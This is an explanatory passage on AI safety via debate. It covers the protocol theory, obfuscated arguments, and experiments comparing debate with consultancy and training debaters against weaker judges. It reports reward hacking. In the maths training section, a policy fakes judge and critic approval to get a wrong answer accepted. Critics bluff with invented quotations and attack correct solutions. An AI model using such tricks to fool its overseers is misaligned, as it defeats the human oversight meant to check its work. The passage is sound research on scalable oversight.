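The other two premises are easiest to see in a long calculation. Suppose a model's answer is that free buses would cut car traffic by 12%, based on a simulation of 1,000 steps. Each step calculates the state of the streets from the result of the step before. The judge has time to check one step. The opponent has run the simulation correctly and got a different figure.

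The first debater must state the result after step 500. If that result is wrong, the first half contains a mistake, so the opponent picks that half. If the result is right, the mistake must come later, so the opponent picks the second half. The first debater then states the result in the middle of the chosen half, and the opponent picks again. Ten halvings narrow the dispute from 1,000 steps to one. The judge checks that step, finds the mistake and declares the opponent the winner. If the simulation had been correct, the procedure would have ended at a correct step and the first debater would have won.

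Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Let H(q) be the judge's yes-or-no verdict on a question q, and suppose the judge's computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, the judge can solve the problems in the class P. If one model proposes an answer x, the judge can settle the problems in NP, where the correct verdict is yes if some x makes H(q, x) true. If an opponent may reply with y, the first model needs an x that makes H(q, x, y) true for every y. Each further exchange adds another "some" or "every". With enough exchanges, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, which includes simulations with exponentially many steps as long as each state is small.

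That proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge never errs. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether debate works with people and real models.

### Flaws that neither side can locate

In the bus simulation, the opponent was assumed to always know which half contained the mistake. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described debates between people in which this assumption failed. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, but neither could find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

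Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number more than 600 digits long. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but doesn't reveal its factors, which nobody has found. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, arguing that it has no factors below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but reliably saying which would amount to factoring the number. Splitting the ranges further raises the same difficulty.

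If the opponent in the bus debate had to guess at each of the ten halvings, the chance of reaching the faulty step would be 1 in 1,024. The judge would almost always check a sound step and rule for the false forecast. If the judge instead sided with any opponent who said there must be a flaw somewhere, a dishonest opponent could use that claim to defeat any long argument, including a correct one.

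Barnes and Christiano don't expect the prime number example to fool a judge, because the judge could see that the proof behind the quick test is much easier to check than the search for factors. They worry more about their physics debates, where they could find no feature that distinguished obfuscated arguments from honest ones. They also describe how a debater can make obfuscated arguments without knowing which claims are false. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then treats the claim as established, uses it to defend the answer, and repeats these steps with another claim.

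They conclude that debate can be trusted only when the argument is small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. They doubt that most important decisions have arguments like that.

### Judges who go wrong at the last step

Even when the debaters reach a single step, the judge still has to assess it correctly. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's existing beliefs. A councillor who is certain that no driver would take a bus may reject a correct step.

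The verdict can also depend on when the debate stops. "AI safety via debate" gives an example in which Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge could reasonably change sides after each statement. The debate should therefore continue until one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Asking for the judge's opinion at several points shows whether it is settling, and if late statements still change it, the debate isn't working.

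Some disputes can't be reduced to one step. If the bus case rests on five weak studies that together make a fair argument, discrediting one study doesn't refute it. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece of evidence, so that an opponent can attack only overconfidence. These confidence levels must be scored carefully. Suppose an honest debater gives a claim a 98% chance of being true and the opponent exaggerates to 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever was closer, the exaggerator wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore use a logarithmic score. The exaggerator then gains 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses 5.3 when it is false, for an average loss of about 0.09.

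A judge's rare errors can also do far more damage in a debate than their frequency suggests. Suppose the judge would misjudge 10 of the 1,000 steps in a correct simulation, so that its error rate on a randomly chosen step is 1%. A dishonest opponent who knows the judge's weaknesses can win every debate by steering it to one of those ten steps. Best-of-N sampling exploits a judge's errors in the same way, but by selecting texts instead of steps.

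### Changes to the rules

Barnes and Christiano address vague claims with cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, and the opponent can later question the copy, which has no record of the debate after that statement. Suppose a debater claims that "traffic" fell, meaning traffic in the centre when the opponent cites the suburbs and traffic in the suburbs when the opponent cites the centre. The copy has to choose one meaning with no record of which area the opponent cited. The judge only needs to recognise that two quoted answers conflict. Cross-examination doesn't expose an obfuscated argument, because the debater making it can answer every question consistently without knowing where the flaw is.

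Another of their rules, which applies directly to persuasive writing, lets a debater accept all the opponent's claims but dispute what they imply together. Every sentence in the case for free buses that mentions only one favourable city may be true. In that case the opponent has no false claim to attack, but can still name the four cities where traffic didn't fall and argue that the conclusion doesn't follow.

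Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed the need for an honest debater to have unlimited computing power. The honest debater needs little more than solving the problem takes, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited power. In one of their protocols, the first debater writes out all 1,000 steps, the opponent names the wrong one, and the judge checks only that step. Obfuscation fails because the opponent can go through the steps one by one. But the first debater has to write the whole argument in steps that a person could check, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this version can be far too long to write, even when the model's own calculation is short.

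The basic protocol assumes that the judge is right about every step. A second protocol allows people to disagree about a step. The first debater predicts what share of raters would accept it, and wins a challenge if the actual share is close enough. This works only if small shifts in opinion about the steps don't add up to a large change in the conclusion. If K is the factor by which such shifts can grow, the number of human judgements needed is proportional to K² and doesn't depend on the length of the argument. With the published constants, the protocol needs about 20 million judgements of the disputed step even when K is 1. A practical version could need fewer if it accepted less certainty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the judge is wrong about some steps, as in the example with ten misjudged steps.

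A more recent protocol keeps the narrowing but changes who has to find the flaw. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) have one debater, the prover, divide a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of these estimates, says whether it is too high or too low, and earns a reward in proportion to the error.

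Suppose the prover divides the 1,000-step argument into ten parts, one of which contains a flaw that neither side can locate. The estimator can say that exactly one part is false and give each part a 10% chance of being false. The whole argument then fails, although each part is probably sound. To win, the prover would have to find a part where the estimate is badly off. If the prover picks a part at random, it is probably sound, and the estimate is wrong by only 10 percentage points. After another division into ten, the error is about one point. The prover therefore can't win by relying on a flaw that it can't locate itself.

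The guarantee for honest provers depends on a condition called ρ-stability, which means that if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. In one of the paper's examples, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies support it. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. If an argument has q parts that must all be true, ρ equals q, the worst possible value. The protocol may therefore reject a correct argument that depends on many steps all being true, but an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument when the condition fails.

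The protocol also assumes that an honest prover knows the answer to every smaller claim, and it treats the human verdict on the last and smallest question as the truth. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that includes q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts each claim is divided into. That term is 128 when q is 2 but more than ten billion when q is 10, so in practice the prover would have to divide each claim into only a few parts. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a revision that corrects an error in the main theorem, caused by their original definition of stability. The same month, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) set out protocols with similar aims that use a single prover and no opponent.

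These results all identify the best strategy under stated rules, but they don't show that training would find it or that a real judge would behave as the proofs require.

### Debate against consultancy

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. The early tests used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, and people played the debaters. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave judges a short time with the passage and found that neither one nor two rounds of debate made their answers more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that judges who couldn't read the passage were more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

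*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that Michael and colleagues attributed the disagreement to three differences in their setup. Their debates ran until the judge was ready to decide, their judges could ask questions, and their debaters had a greater advantage over judges who hadn't seen the text. The last difference especially matters for interpreting the result, because a debater can help such a judge just by supplying the relevant passage.

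Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with language models. They chose hard QuALITY questions about science-fiction stories and gave the judge the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the story but the judge couldn't. Each debate had three rounds, and a program marked whether each quotation really appeared in the story. Consultants had to defend the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. Transcripts in both protocols had the same limit of 900 words. The judges' accuracy was as follows:

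| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Language models that read the story themselves scored 92.5%, so debate closed much of the gap. In an earlier study, people with access to the story scored 89%, though Khan and colleagues expected people to score higher on the questions they had selected. Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference, which counts against one of Michael and colleagues' explanations. Human judges could also tell when to trust their verdicts. When they could not question the debaters, they were at least 75% confident in about two thirds of their verdicts, and 94% of those were right.

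### Why persuasive debaters helped and persuasive consultants didn't

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive using best-of-N sampling, in which a model that hadn't seen the story chose the arguments most likely to convince the judge. In some cases the models also revised their arguments after criticism. More persuasive consultants lowered the judge's accuracy, while more persuasive debaters raised it.

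The result for consultants follows partly from arithmetic. Suppose the judge believes 80% of the consultants who defend the right answer and 50% of those who defend the wrong one. The judge is then right in 80% of the first group and 50% of the second, an average of 65%. If optimisation raises the shares believed to 90% and 75%, the judge is right in 90% and 25% of cases, an average of 57.5%. If consultants always persuaded the judge, the judge would be right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

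In a debate, the judge chooses between two models that have had the same optimisation. Accuracy rises only if the extra skill helps the model with the right answer more, and Khan and colleagues found that it did. They gave 20 debaters separate Elo ratings, as used in chess, for defending right and wrong answers. The more persuasive a debater was overall, the larger its advantage when defending the right answer rather than the wrong one.

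The quotations probably explain much of this. The story contains more support for the right answer, and human judges in debates most often erred because the honest debater had chosen weak quotations. Choosing better ones can correct that. The dishonest debater has less to choose from and faces an opponent who has read the same story. Khan and colleagues suggest that consultants behaved differently because their developers had already trained them to defend correct answers well, so optimisation had more room to improve their defence of wrong ones.

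A developer who trains a single model to write a convincing bus case is using a form of consultancy. The models in Wen and colleagues' experiments also argued without an opponent, and training made their mistakes harder to catch. But the advantage of debate in Khan's experiments depends on evidence the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the check on quotations, a debater could have invented a different story in which the wrong answer was right. A bus debate in which both sides could make up surveys would have the same weakness. Khan's experiments also optimised arguments only lightly, by choosing among sixteen versions, compared with the training that later researchers tried.

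### When the judge can already see the evidence

In 2024 Kenton and colleagues compared debate and consultancy on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images. Weak language models judged stronger ones, and the judges often had all the relevant information. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes the benefits of debate in these settings as weak or absent. Much of debate's advantage on QuALITY may therefore have come from showing the judge passages it couldn't otherwise see.

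Kenton and colleagues also tried a version in which one debater chose its own side. Consultancy may look worse than it would in practice when a consultant must defend an answer it would otherwise reject, so Elasky and colleagues let both debaters choose their positions. In their version of debate, a proposer solves a problem and argues for its solution, and a critic agrees or disagrees. Their version of consultancy is the same but has no critic. In both, the judge sees the problem and the solution and decides whether the solution is correct.

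They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model played both proposer and critic and the weaker one judged. They measured the judge's accuracy by macro-F1, as Mahmoud and colleagues did for rubric verifiers. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had checked the solution for itself:

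| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | Programs | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss 120B and 20B | Programs | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

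The first three gains were statistically significant, though a simpler judge prompt reduced the gain for the larger Qwen pair to 7.3 points. The last two differences could be due to chance.

In the three successful pairs, debate lowered the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and barely changed the share of right solutions it rejected. Wrongly accepted solutions are the errors that training would reinforce. A proposer arguing alone made judges more willing to accept its solution whether or not it was right. The critic gave judges a specific reason to reject a solution, such as an input for which the program failed.

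Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's objections. For example, if the critic of a bus case says that traffic fell in only one of five cities, the judge can check this by looking at the five studies. Noting that the critic disputes the evidence, then deciding by general impression, is only summarising. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show what happens when only one holds. Elasky and colleagues present the rule as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs.

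The judges gained little from a longer exchange. In the successful pairs, judges that saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't help either, on the two programming pairs where Elasky and colleagues tried it. A shorter procedure with one answer, one critique and one verdict therefore seems to work as well for labelling answers.

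This differs from the debates Irving and colleagues had in mind, in which successive replies narrow the dispute to something the judge can check. The judges here could already check an objection once they knew where to look. Their scores also came within 3 points of the critic's own, so a developer could have had almost the same labels by asking the critic alone. That would be risky if the critic were trained to win, because training would then reward it for a particular verdict, which isn't true of an untrained critic.

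Elasky and colleagues suggest testing both conditions on a sample of the real task before relying on debate. They used programs and puzzles because a computer can check the answers, and they didn't train a policy on the judges' labels. Whether a critic would help as much with a persuasive essay remains untested. The mechanism could also work for statements about surveys that the judge can open, but there is less reason to expect it to work for a dispute about which objection is stronger.

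### Questions without a right answer

Much persuasive writing is about values as well as facts. Even if everyone agreed on how free buses affect traffic, the council could disagree about whether they are worth the money. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) held debates on moral dilemmas and contested opinions in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They asked four models each question five times and again in different words, and treated a stable answer as the model's belief. All four models gave consistent answers to 145 of the 300 questions.

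The researchers then told a model that the judge was a kind of person likely to disagree with its belief, and let it choose which side to defend. In both debate and consultancy, models tended to choose the side they expected the judge to favour, which would be sycophancy with real readers. The real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was instructed to be objective, so the models were adapting to a description rather than to behaviour they had observed.

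Models persuaded the judge more often when they defended their own beliefs. That fits the claim that lying is harder, if lying means arguing against one's belief, but it doesn't show that truth has an advantage, because a model defending a false belief it holds would also be more persuasive. The judge may also have shared some of the debaters' beliefs, since language models learn from similar text.

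GPT-5 compared arguments that the same model had written for and against that model's own belief, and it rated those against higher, especially for clarity and relevance. The more persuasive arguments were therefore not the ones rated higher for quality. The persuasion result came from a different judge, which followed a whole debate, while GPT-5 compared arguments directly, so the change of judge or of task might explain the conflict. Still, a developer can't assume that a text rated highly for relevance would win a debate.

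Speaking order also mattered. The judge favoured the second debater when that debater could see and answer the first one's latest argument. Irving and colleagues had measured this advantage with pixels. Simultaneous statements prevent it, and Carro and colleagues also swapped the order in which the judge read those statements.

### Ranking models by debate

Debates can also test the models themselves. In *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*, Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban (2024) ranked nine models by having each pair debate 25 open questions, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping roles the second time, and a model won a question only if it won both debates. This removes any advantage from having the easier side or the last word.

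GPT-4 judged the debates. Its instructions listed clarity, factuality and use of evidence, rebuttal, logical consistency, persuasiveness, conciseness and coherence, much like a rubric for a persuasive essay. When Moniri and colleagues asked it for the main reason behind each verdict, it most often named clarity or coherence. A judge can assess both of these from the transcript alone, but often can't assess factuality that way.

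The ranking closely matched the one from users' votes on Chatbot Arena, with only three of the 36 pairs of models in the opposite order. Three student volunteers also judged 50 debates each between two of the models, and agreed with GPT-4 on 81.3% of them. GPT-4 itself came first, but users also ranked it highly, so favouritism isn't necessarily the reason.

Agreement with Chatbot Arena shows that debates can predict which models people prefer, at much lower cost than collecting votes, but not that the winners argue more truthfully. Moniri and colleagues acknowledge that a weak judge, like human voters, rewards models for seeming factual. Exchanging roles doesn't correct this, because a model can invent believable figures for either side. For specialist subjects, Moniri and colleagues suggest a judge that can look up the claims. A model that invented a traffic study could then lose the point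 even if its opponent didn't notice.

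## What happens when debaters are trained to win

In most of the debates described so far, researchers either told models to argue or kept the best of a few attempts. Training the models on the judge's verdicts, as Irving and colleagues proposed, gives the critic the same incentive as the writer, because either can win by arguing well or by learning what misleads the judge.

### The training game

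A single policy usually plays both proposer and critic, with different instructions for each role. The proposer answers a question, and the critic attacks the answer. A weaker model, frozen during training, then judges whether the answer is correct. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the judge votes eight times on each exchange. The proposer's reward is its share of the votes, r, and the critic's is 1 − r.

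Suppose six of the eight votes accept the bus case. The proposer gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. If other attacks on the same case earned an average of 0.10, an algorithm like GRPO makes this attack more probable even though it lost. Whether the case is true affects the two rewards only through the judge's votes.

To see whether the judge is still reliable, researchers compare its verdicts with an answer key that they keep out of training. Simple accuracy can mislead when most answers are right, because a judge that accepts everything then looks good. Kenton and colleagues therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

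MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. In this invented example, 75 of 100 answers are right:

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | MCC |
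|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 85% | 0.58 |
| Fooled by the proposer | 74 of 75 | 23 of 25 | 76% | 0.17 |
| Fooled by the critic | 30 of 75 | 3 of 25 | 52% | 0.26 |

The judge fooled by the proposer is still right about three quarters of the answers, but its verdicts contain little information about which answers are good. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject good answers, so it can detect hacking by either side.

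### Early training on story questions

A 2023 progress update from Anthropic, by Ansh Radhakrishnan, covered the earliest work on training language models to debate as a way of supervising them. Versions of Claude 2 debated questions about QuALITY stories and judged the debates. In interim results, the judge's accuracy rose from 73% to 78%, but the judge was also trained, so the gain may not have come from training the debaters. Arnesen and colleagues, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), say this earlier work failed to show a significant increase.

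Arnesen and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a form of DPO. Each debater defended an assigned answer, and its reward for a speech was the judge's expected confidence in that answer at the end of the debate. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo they had fine-tuned on human verdicts, partly because the original model agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time. The judge could read only the passages the debaters quoted.

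Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, whereas training consultants didn't change it. The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before. The trained consultants quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. Win rates under the original judge and an untrained GPT-4o judge had a correlation of 0.98 for the debaters but 0.51 for the consultants, who had apparently learned more about the original judge's quirks.

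Refutation showed little sign of helping. Over all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time with debate, 75% when it read two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments, and 68% with a single consultant. One-turn debates, in which the debaters could not respond to each other, produced verdicts as accurate as two-turn debates. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from showing the judge the evidence for both answers.

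### Debate against a judge that the policy outgrows

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed the hidden story. They used maths problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school competition, and the judge could read everything except the debaters' private reasoning. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Working alone, the judge solved about 67% of the half of the problems kept back for testing. The policy started slightly below that but soon overtook it, as a new model might overtake an older one that judges its training.

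The researchers compared debate with a baseline in which the judge saw only the proposer's solution. In the baseline, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell and the policy's accuracy rose and then declined. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the policy held its accuracy after peaking. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% in a run that used the answer key as the reward (RLVR). Debate recovered about 45% of the difference between the baseline and RLVR.

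A gain of two percentage points is small. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was higher, but they warn that this figure is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent. The comparison also used only three baseline runs and four debate runs. Holding the peak is more useful than raising it slightly, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

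Some of that stability may have come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer, so the debating proposer had less opportunity to find tricks by any given step. But slower training probably isn't the whole explanation. When Kenton and colleagues matched proposers and critics from slightly different points in one run, the critic seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the run and the proposer after about 40%, yet accuracy didn't collapse afterwards. A baseline with the same low learning rate would be a better test.

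The baseline's tricks were crude. In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile one at a time, in order, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the solver must count the possible afternoon typing orders. The policy's solution assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch, so it counted only the possible sets of letters remaining from 1 to 7, which gave 2⁷, or 128. But if k of those seven letters remain, the secretary could type letter 9 at any of k + 1 points among them, or could have typed it before lunch. Adding up k + 2 orders for every possible set of remaining letters gives 704.

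The policy added fake comments to this wrong solution in which the judge and a critic approved each step, although the baseline had no critic. The judge repeated the policy's reasoning and accepted the answer 128. About 90% of outputs contained such impersonation 30% of the way through the run, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

With debate, the proposer did not use these tricks, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. A short critique could expose an error. In one algebra problem, the proposer calculated a minimum at a value that no permitted numbers could produce. The critic pointed this out in fewer than 100 words, and the judge checked the claim and rejected the answer. This is close to what Irving and colleagues had hoped for, since the critic directed the judge to the step that mattered.

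Tricks also generalise across problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training data to a fifth, the gap between reward on training problems and on new ones widened a lot for the policy trained on the answer key, but only a little for the baseline. Their explanation is that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, whereas solving each problem requires more specific knowledge. In persuasive writing, a confident tone could generalise in the same way.

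### A weaker judge and a second reply

The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so it could seldom solve a problem alone. The baseline now hacked it quickly. Adding a critic slowed this, and letting the proposer answer the critic helped more. With that rebuttal, the policy nearly matched the accuracy it had reached with the ordinary judge and a critic but no rebuttal. In preliminary runs with the ordinary judge, adding a rebuttal had shown no benefit.

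The debaters' arguments were less encouraging. Against the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It invented quotations from the proposer's solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, using capitals and bold type for emphasis. The proposer also used capitals and bold type, and made accusations of its own. The judge nevertheless paid more attention to the mathematics after a rebuttal than after a critique alone. Perhaps the proposer's objections prompted it to return to the solution, but Kenton and colleagues don't claim to know why.

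The proposer was also told to give a convincing solution with a wrong final answer, and in some runs the critic was told to push the judge towards the wrong verdict. Early on, the proposer made inexplicable leaps and once wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. Later it ignored the instruction, solved the problems, and reached about the same peak accuracy as in the ordinary runs. The judge accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, so solving the problem was an easier way to win than hiding a mistake.

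Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since an instruction is easier to override than a learned habit. Rewards also overrode good instructions. The critic's standard prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded that a solution was correct, and it behaved just like a critic prompted for the strongest evidence against the solution.

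### How critics take over

In preliminary runs without a limit on the critic's visible output, its critiques grew much longer and it soon won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that the policy's accuracy collapsed. The critic was exploiting the judge's preference for long text rather than finding real mistakes in nearly every solution. The proposer could also have exploited this preference, but the critic had the advantage of reading the solution first and needing only one objection that worked. The proposer had to prepare for every possible objection in advance.

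If the critic wins nearly every time, all proposals receive rewards close to zero. The rewards then provide little training signal, since a right answer that gets no votes gets the same reward as a wrong one. The remaining differences in reward may come from noise or from how well each proposal withstands the critic's style.

The researchers restored the balance by deducting points from critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. The critic could still reason privately at any length. Accuracy was similar at all three limits, although at 150 words the critic used more emphatic language and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues believe that, with current models, critics will hack the judge unless something restrains them.

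Some true objections take more than the 150-word limit to explain. The limit is generous for a 200-word bus case, but a 50-page transport study might contain a mistake that becomes apparent only when somebody compares two tables and explains why one uses the wrong baseline year. If the critic can't fit that in, it will do better with a simpler complaint, and the judge may accept the study. The experiments used problems with short solutions, so they don't show how much the limit would weaken criticism of longer work.

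### The same game with a different result

At about the same time, Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained one policy as both proposer and critic on mathematics, but their critic hacked the judge. They tried a shorter game, in which the critic replied once to the proposal, and a longer one, in which the proposer answered the critique and the critic then spoke again.

The share of correct proposals rose in every run. With a weak judge, both versions of debate did better than training against the judge alone and worse than training on the answer key. With a stronger judge, which could already tell correct proposals from incorrect ones almost perfectly, the methods produced similar results. But in the longer game the judge rejected more and more correct proposals. The weak judge's agreement with the answer key fell sharply after the first 50 steps.

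The critic had learned to attack every proposal in extremely harsh terms, even correct ones. Sometimes it said in its first turn that a solution looked correct, then called it wrong in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer respond. The stronger judge also became less reliable, though more slowly.

Proposals can improve even under a judge that rejects most right answers, because training depends on which answers earn more reward. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Right answers then earn four times as much reward on average, so training favours them. If the critic's attacks eventually lowered both rates to 3%, training would no longer favour right answers.

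The main differences between the experiments were as follows:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard competition mathematics, on which the policy started below 67% | Easier competition mathematics, on which the policy started near its limit |
| Policy | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3 30B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, also tried without reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B, also the Qwen3 model itself |
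| Last speaker | The critic, or the proposer where there was a rebuttal | The critic |
| Limits | 50 to 150 words for critiques and rebuttals, with free private reasoning | 768 tokens for each statement and each stretch of private reasoning |
| Judge during training | Stayed reliable for much longer than in the baseline | Rejected more correct answers |

Speaking last can't explain the difference by itself, because the critic also spoke last in the main DeepMind runs. But a critic that speaks twice can withhold its real objection until the end, which wasn't possible in those runs.

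The length limit is a more likely explanation. A statement of 768 tokens is well over 500 words, several times what Kenton and colleagues allowed, and Kenton's critics came to dominate when they had no limit. The judge's strength also mattered in both experiments. Kenton's critics bluffed far more against the weakened judge, even with a limit, and Wells's critics succeeded sooner against the weaker judge.

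Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems. When a policy solves nearly all of them, its critic has few mistakes to find and can raise its reward mainly by attacking correct answers. They also believe the easier problems led Wells and colleagues to restrict the policy's private reasoning. A critic with less room to check a solution would find fewer real mistakes, which would make harsh language relatively more rewarding.

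All of these explanations are plausible, and the two experiments differ in too many ways to show which are correct. Wells and colleagues also showed results from only one random seed. A useful next experiment would change only the word limit in their game, since that explanation has the clearest support from both experiments.

### Whether the critic needs training

In 2026, Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate training, used best-of-N sampling to simulate training both debaters. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In games with a rebuttal, it also wrote 20 replies to each critique. With rebuttals, this came to about 52,500 responses and $500 per question. A smaller Qwen model then estimated the probability that each solution was correct.

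The method selects solutions by how well they survive criticism. Suppose one bus case has a 90% chance of acceptance after a weak critique but 20% after the strongest one, while another has a 70% chance after the weak critique and 60% after the strongest. A proposer facing a weak critic would choose the first case, and one facing the strongest critic would choose the second. The researchers could strengthen one debater without changing the other by adjusting how many solutions and critiques each side could choose from.

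One experiment used 28 questions from programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. Selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles, but on programming it lowered accuracy while the judge's approval rose. Adding a critic removed this effect. Rebuttals improved results on programming and puzzles but worsened them on proofs. On programming and puzzles, debate also did better than letting the proposer reason at greater length.

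Choosing the strongest of ten critiques instead of a random one made no significant difference to accuracy overall. A commenter on the Arcadia Alignment report reported that averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while choosing the harshest one added little in most settings. If that result holds, a developer could ask an untrained critic for several critiques and avoid teaching a model to attack correct work.

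The DeepMind results are less favourable to that plan. In preliminary runs, frozen critics did no better than the baseline, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because best-of-N applies much less optimisation pressure than reinforcement learning, where a proposer trained for many steps can learn what a fixed critic misses and exploit it on every question. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect tricks that carry over between questions, and that its samples were too noisy to rule out a small benefit from stronger critics.

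When stronger critiques did help, they usually contained a specific counterexample. In one programming problem, the program had to calculate the expected number of steps a random walker needs to visit every point on a tree. The faulty program's formula gives 6 when the walker starts in the middle of three points in a row. The winning critique put the correct number at 4, and the judge gave the program no chance of being correct.

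The right number is 5, because the walker needs one step to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other. The critique therefore identified a case where the program fails, but its calculation was wrong. A weaker critique included a calculation for the same case, wrongly confirmed 6 as the answer, and left the judge 59% confident in the program. An objection that the judge accepts earns the same reward whether it is sound or right only by luck.

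### Does training to persuade improve generalisation?

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* that rewarding a model for correct answers encourages memorisation, while competing to convince a judge makes it give reasons that also work on new questions.

The researchers tested this by evolving prompts, without changing any model's weights. They started with 35 short instructions in seven families, including logic, authority, flattery and deception. Qwen 2.5 models used these instructions to debate questions about QuALITY stories, which the judge couldn't read. In each of 20 generations, the researchers dropped half the instructions and had a model write variations on the rest. One version of the experiment kept the instructions that won the most debates. The other paired instructions and kept the pairs that most often led the judge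 to the right answer.

The researchers then measured the gap between the judge's accuracy on the questions used for selection and its accuracy on new ones. In about 83% of the conditions, the gap was smaller for the instructions selected to win, by up to 13.94 percentage points. With the 32-billion-parameter model, this advantage was unclear in some settings and slightly reversed with 100 questions.

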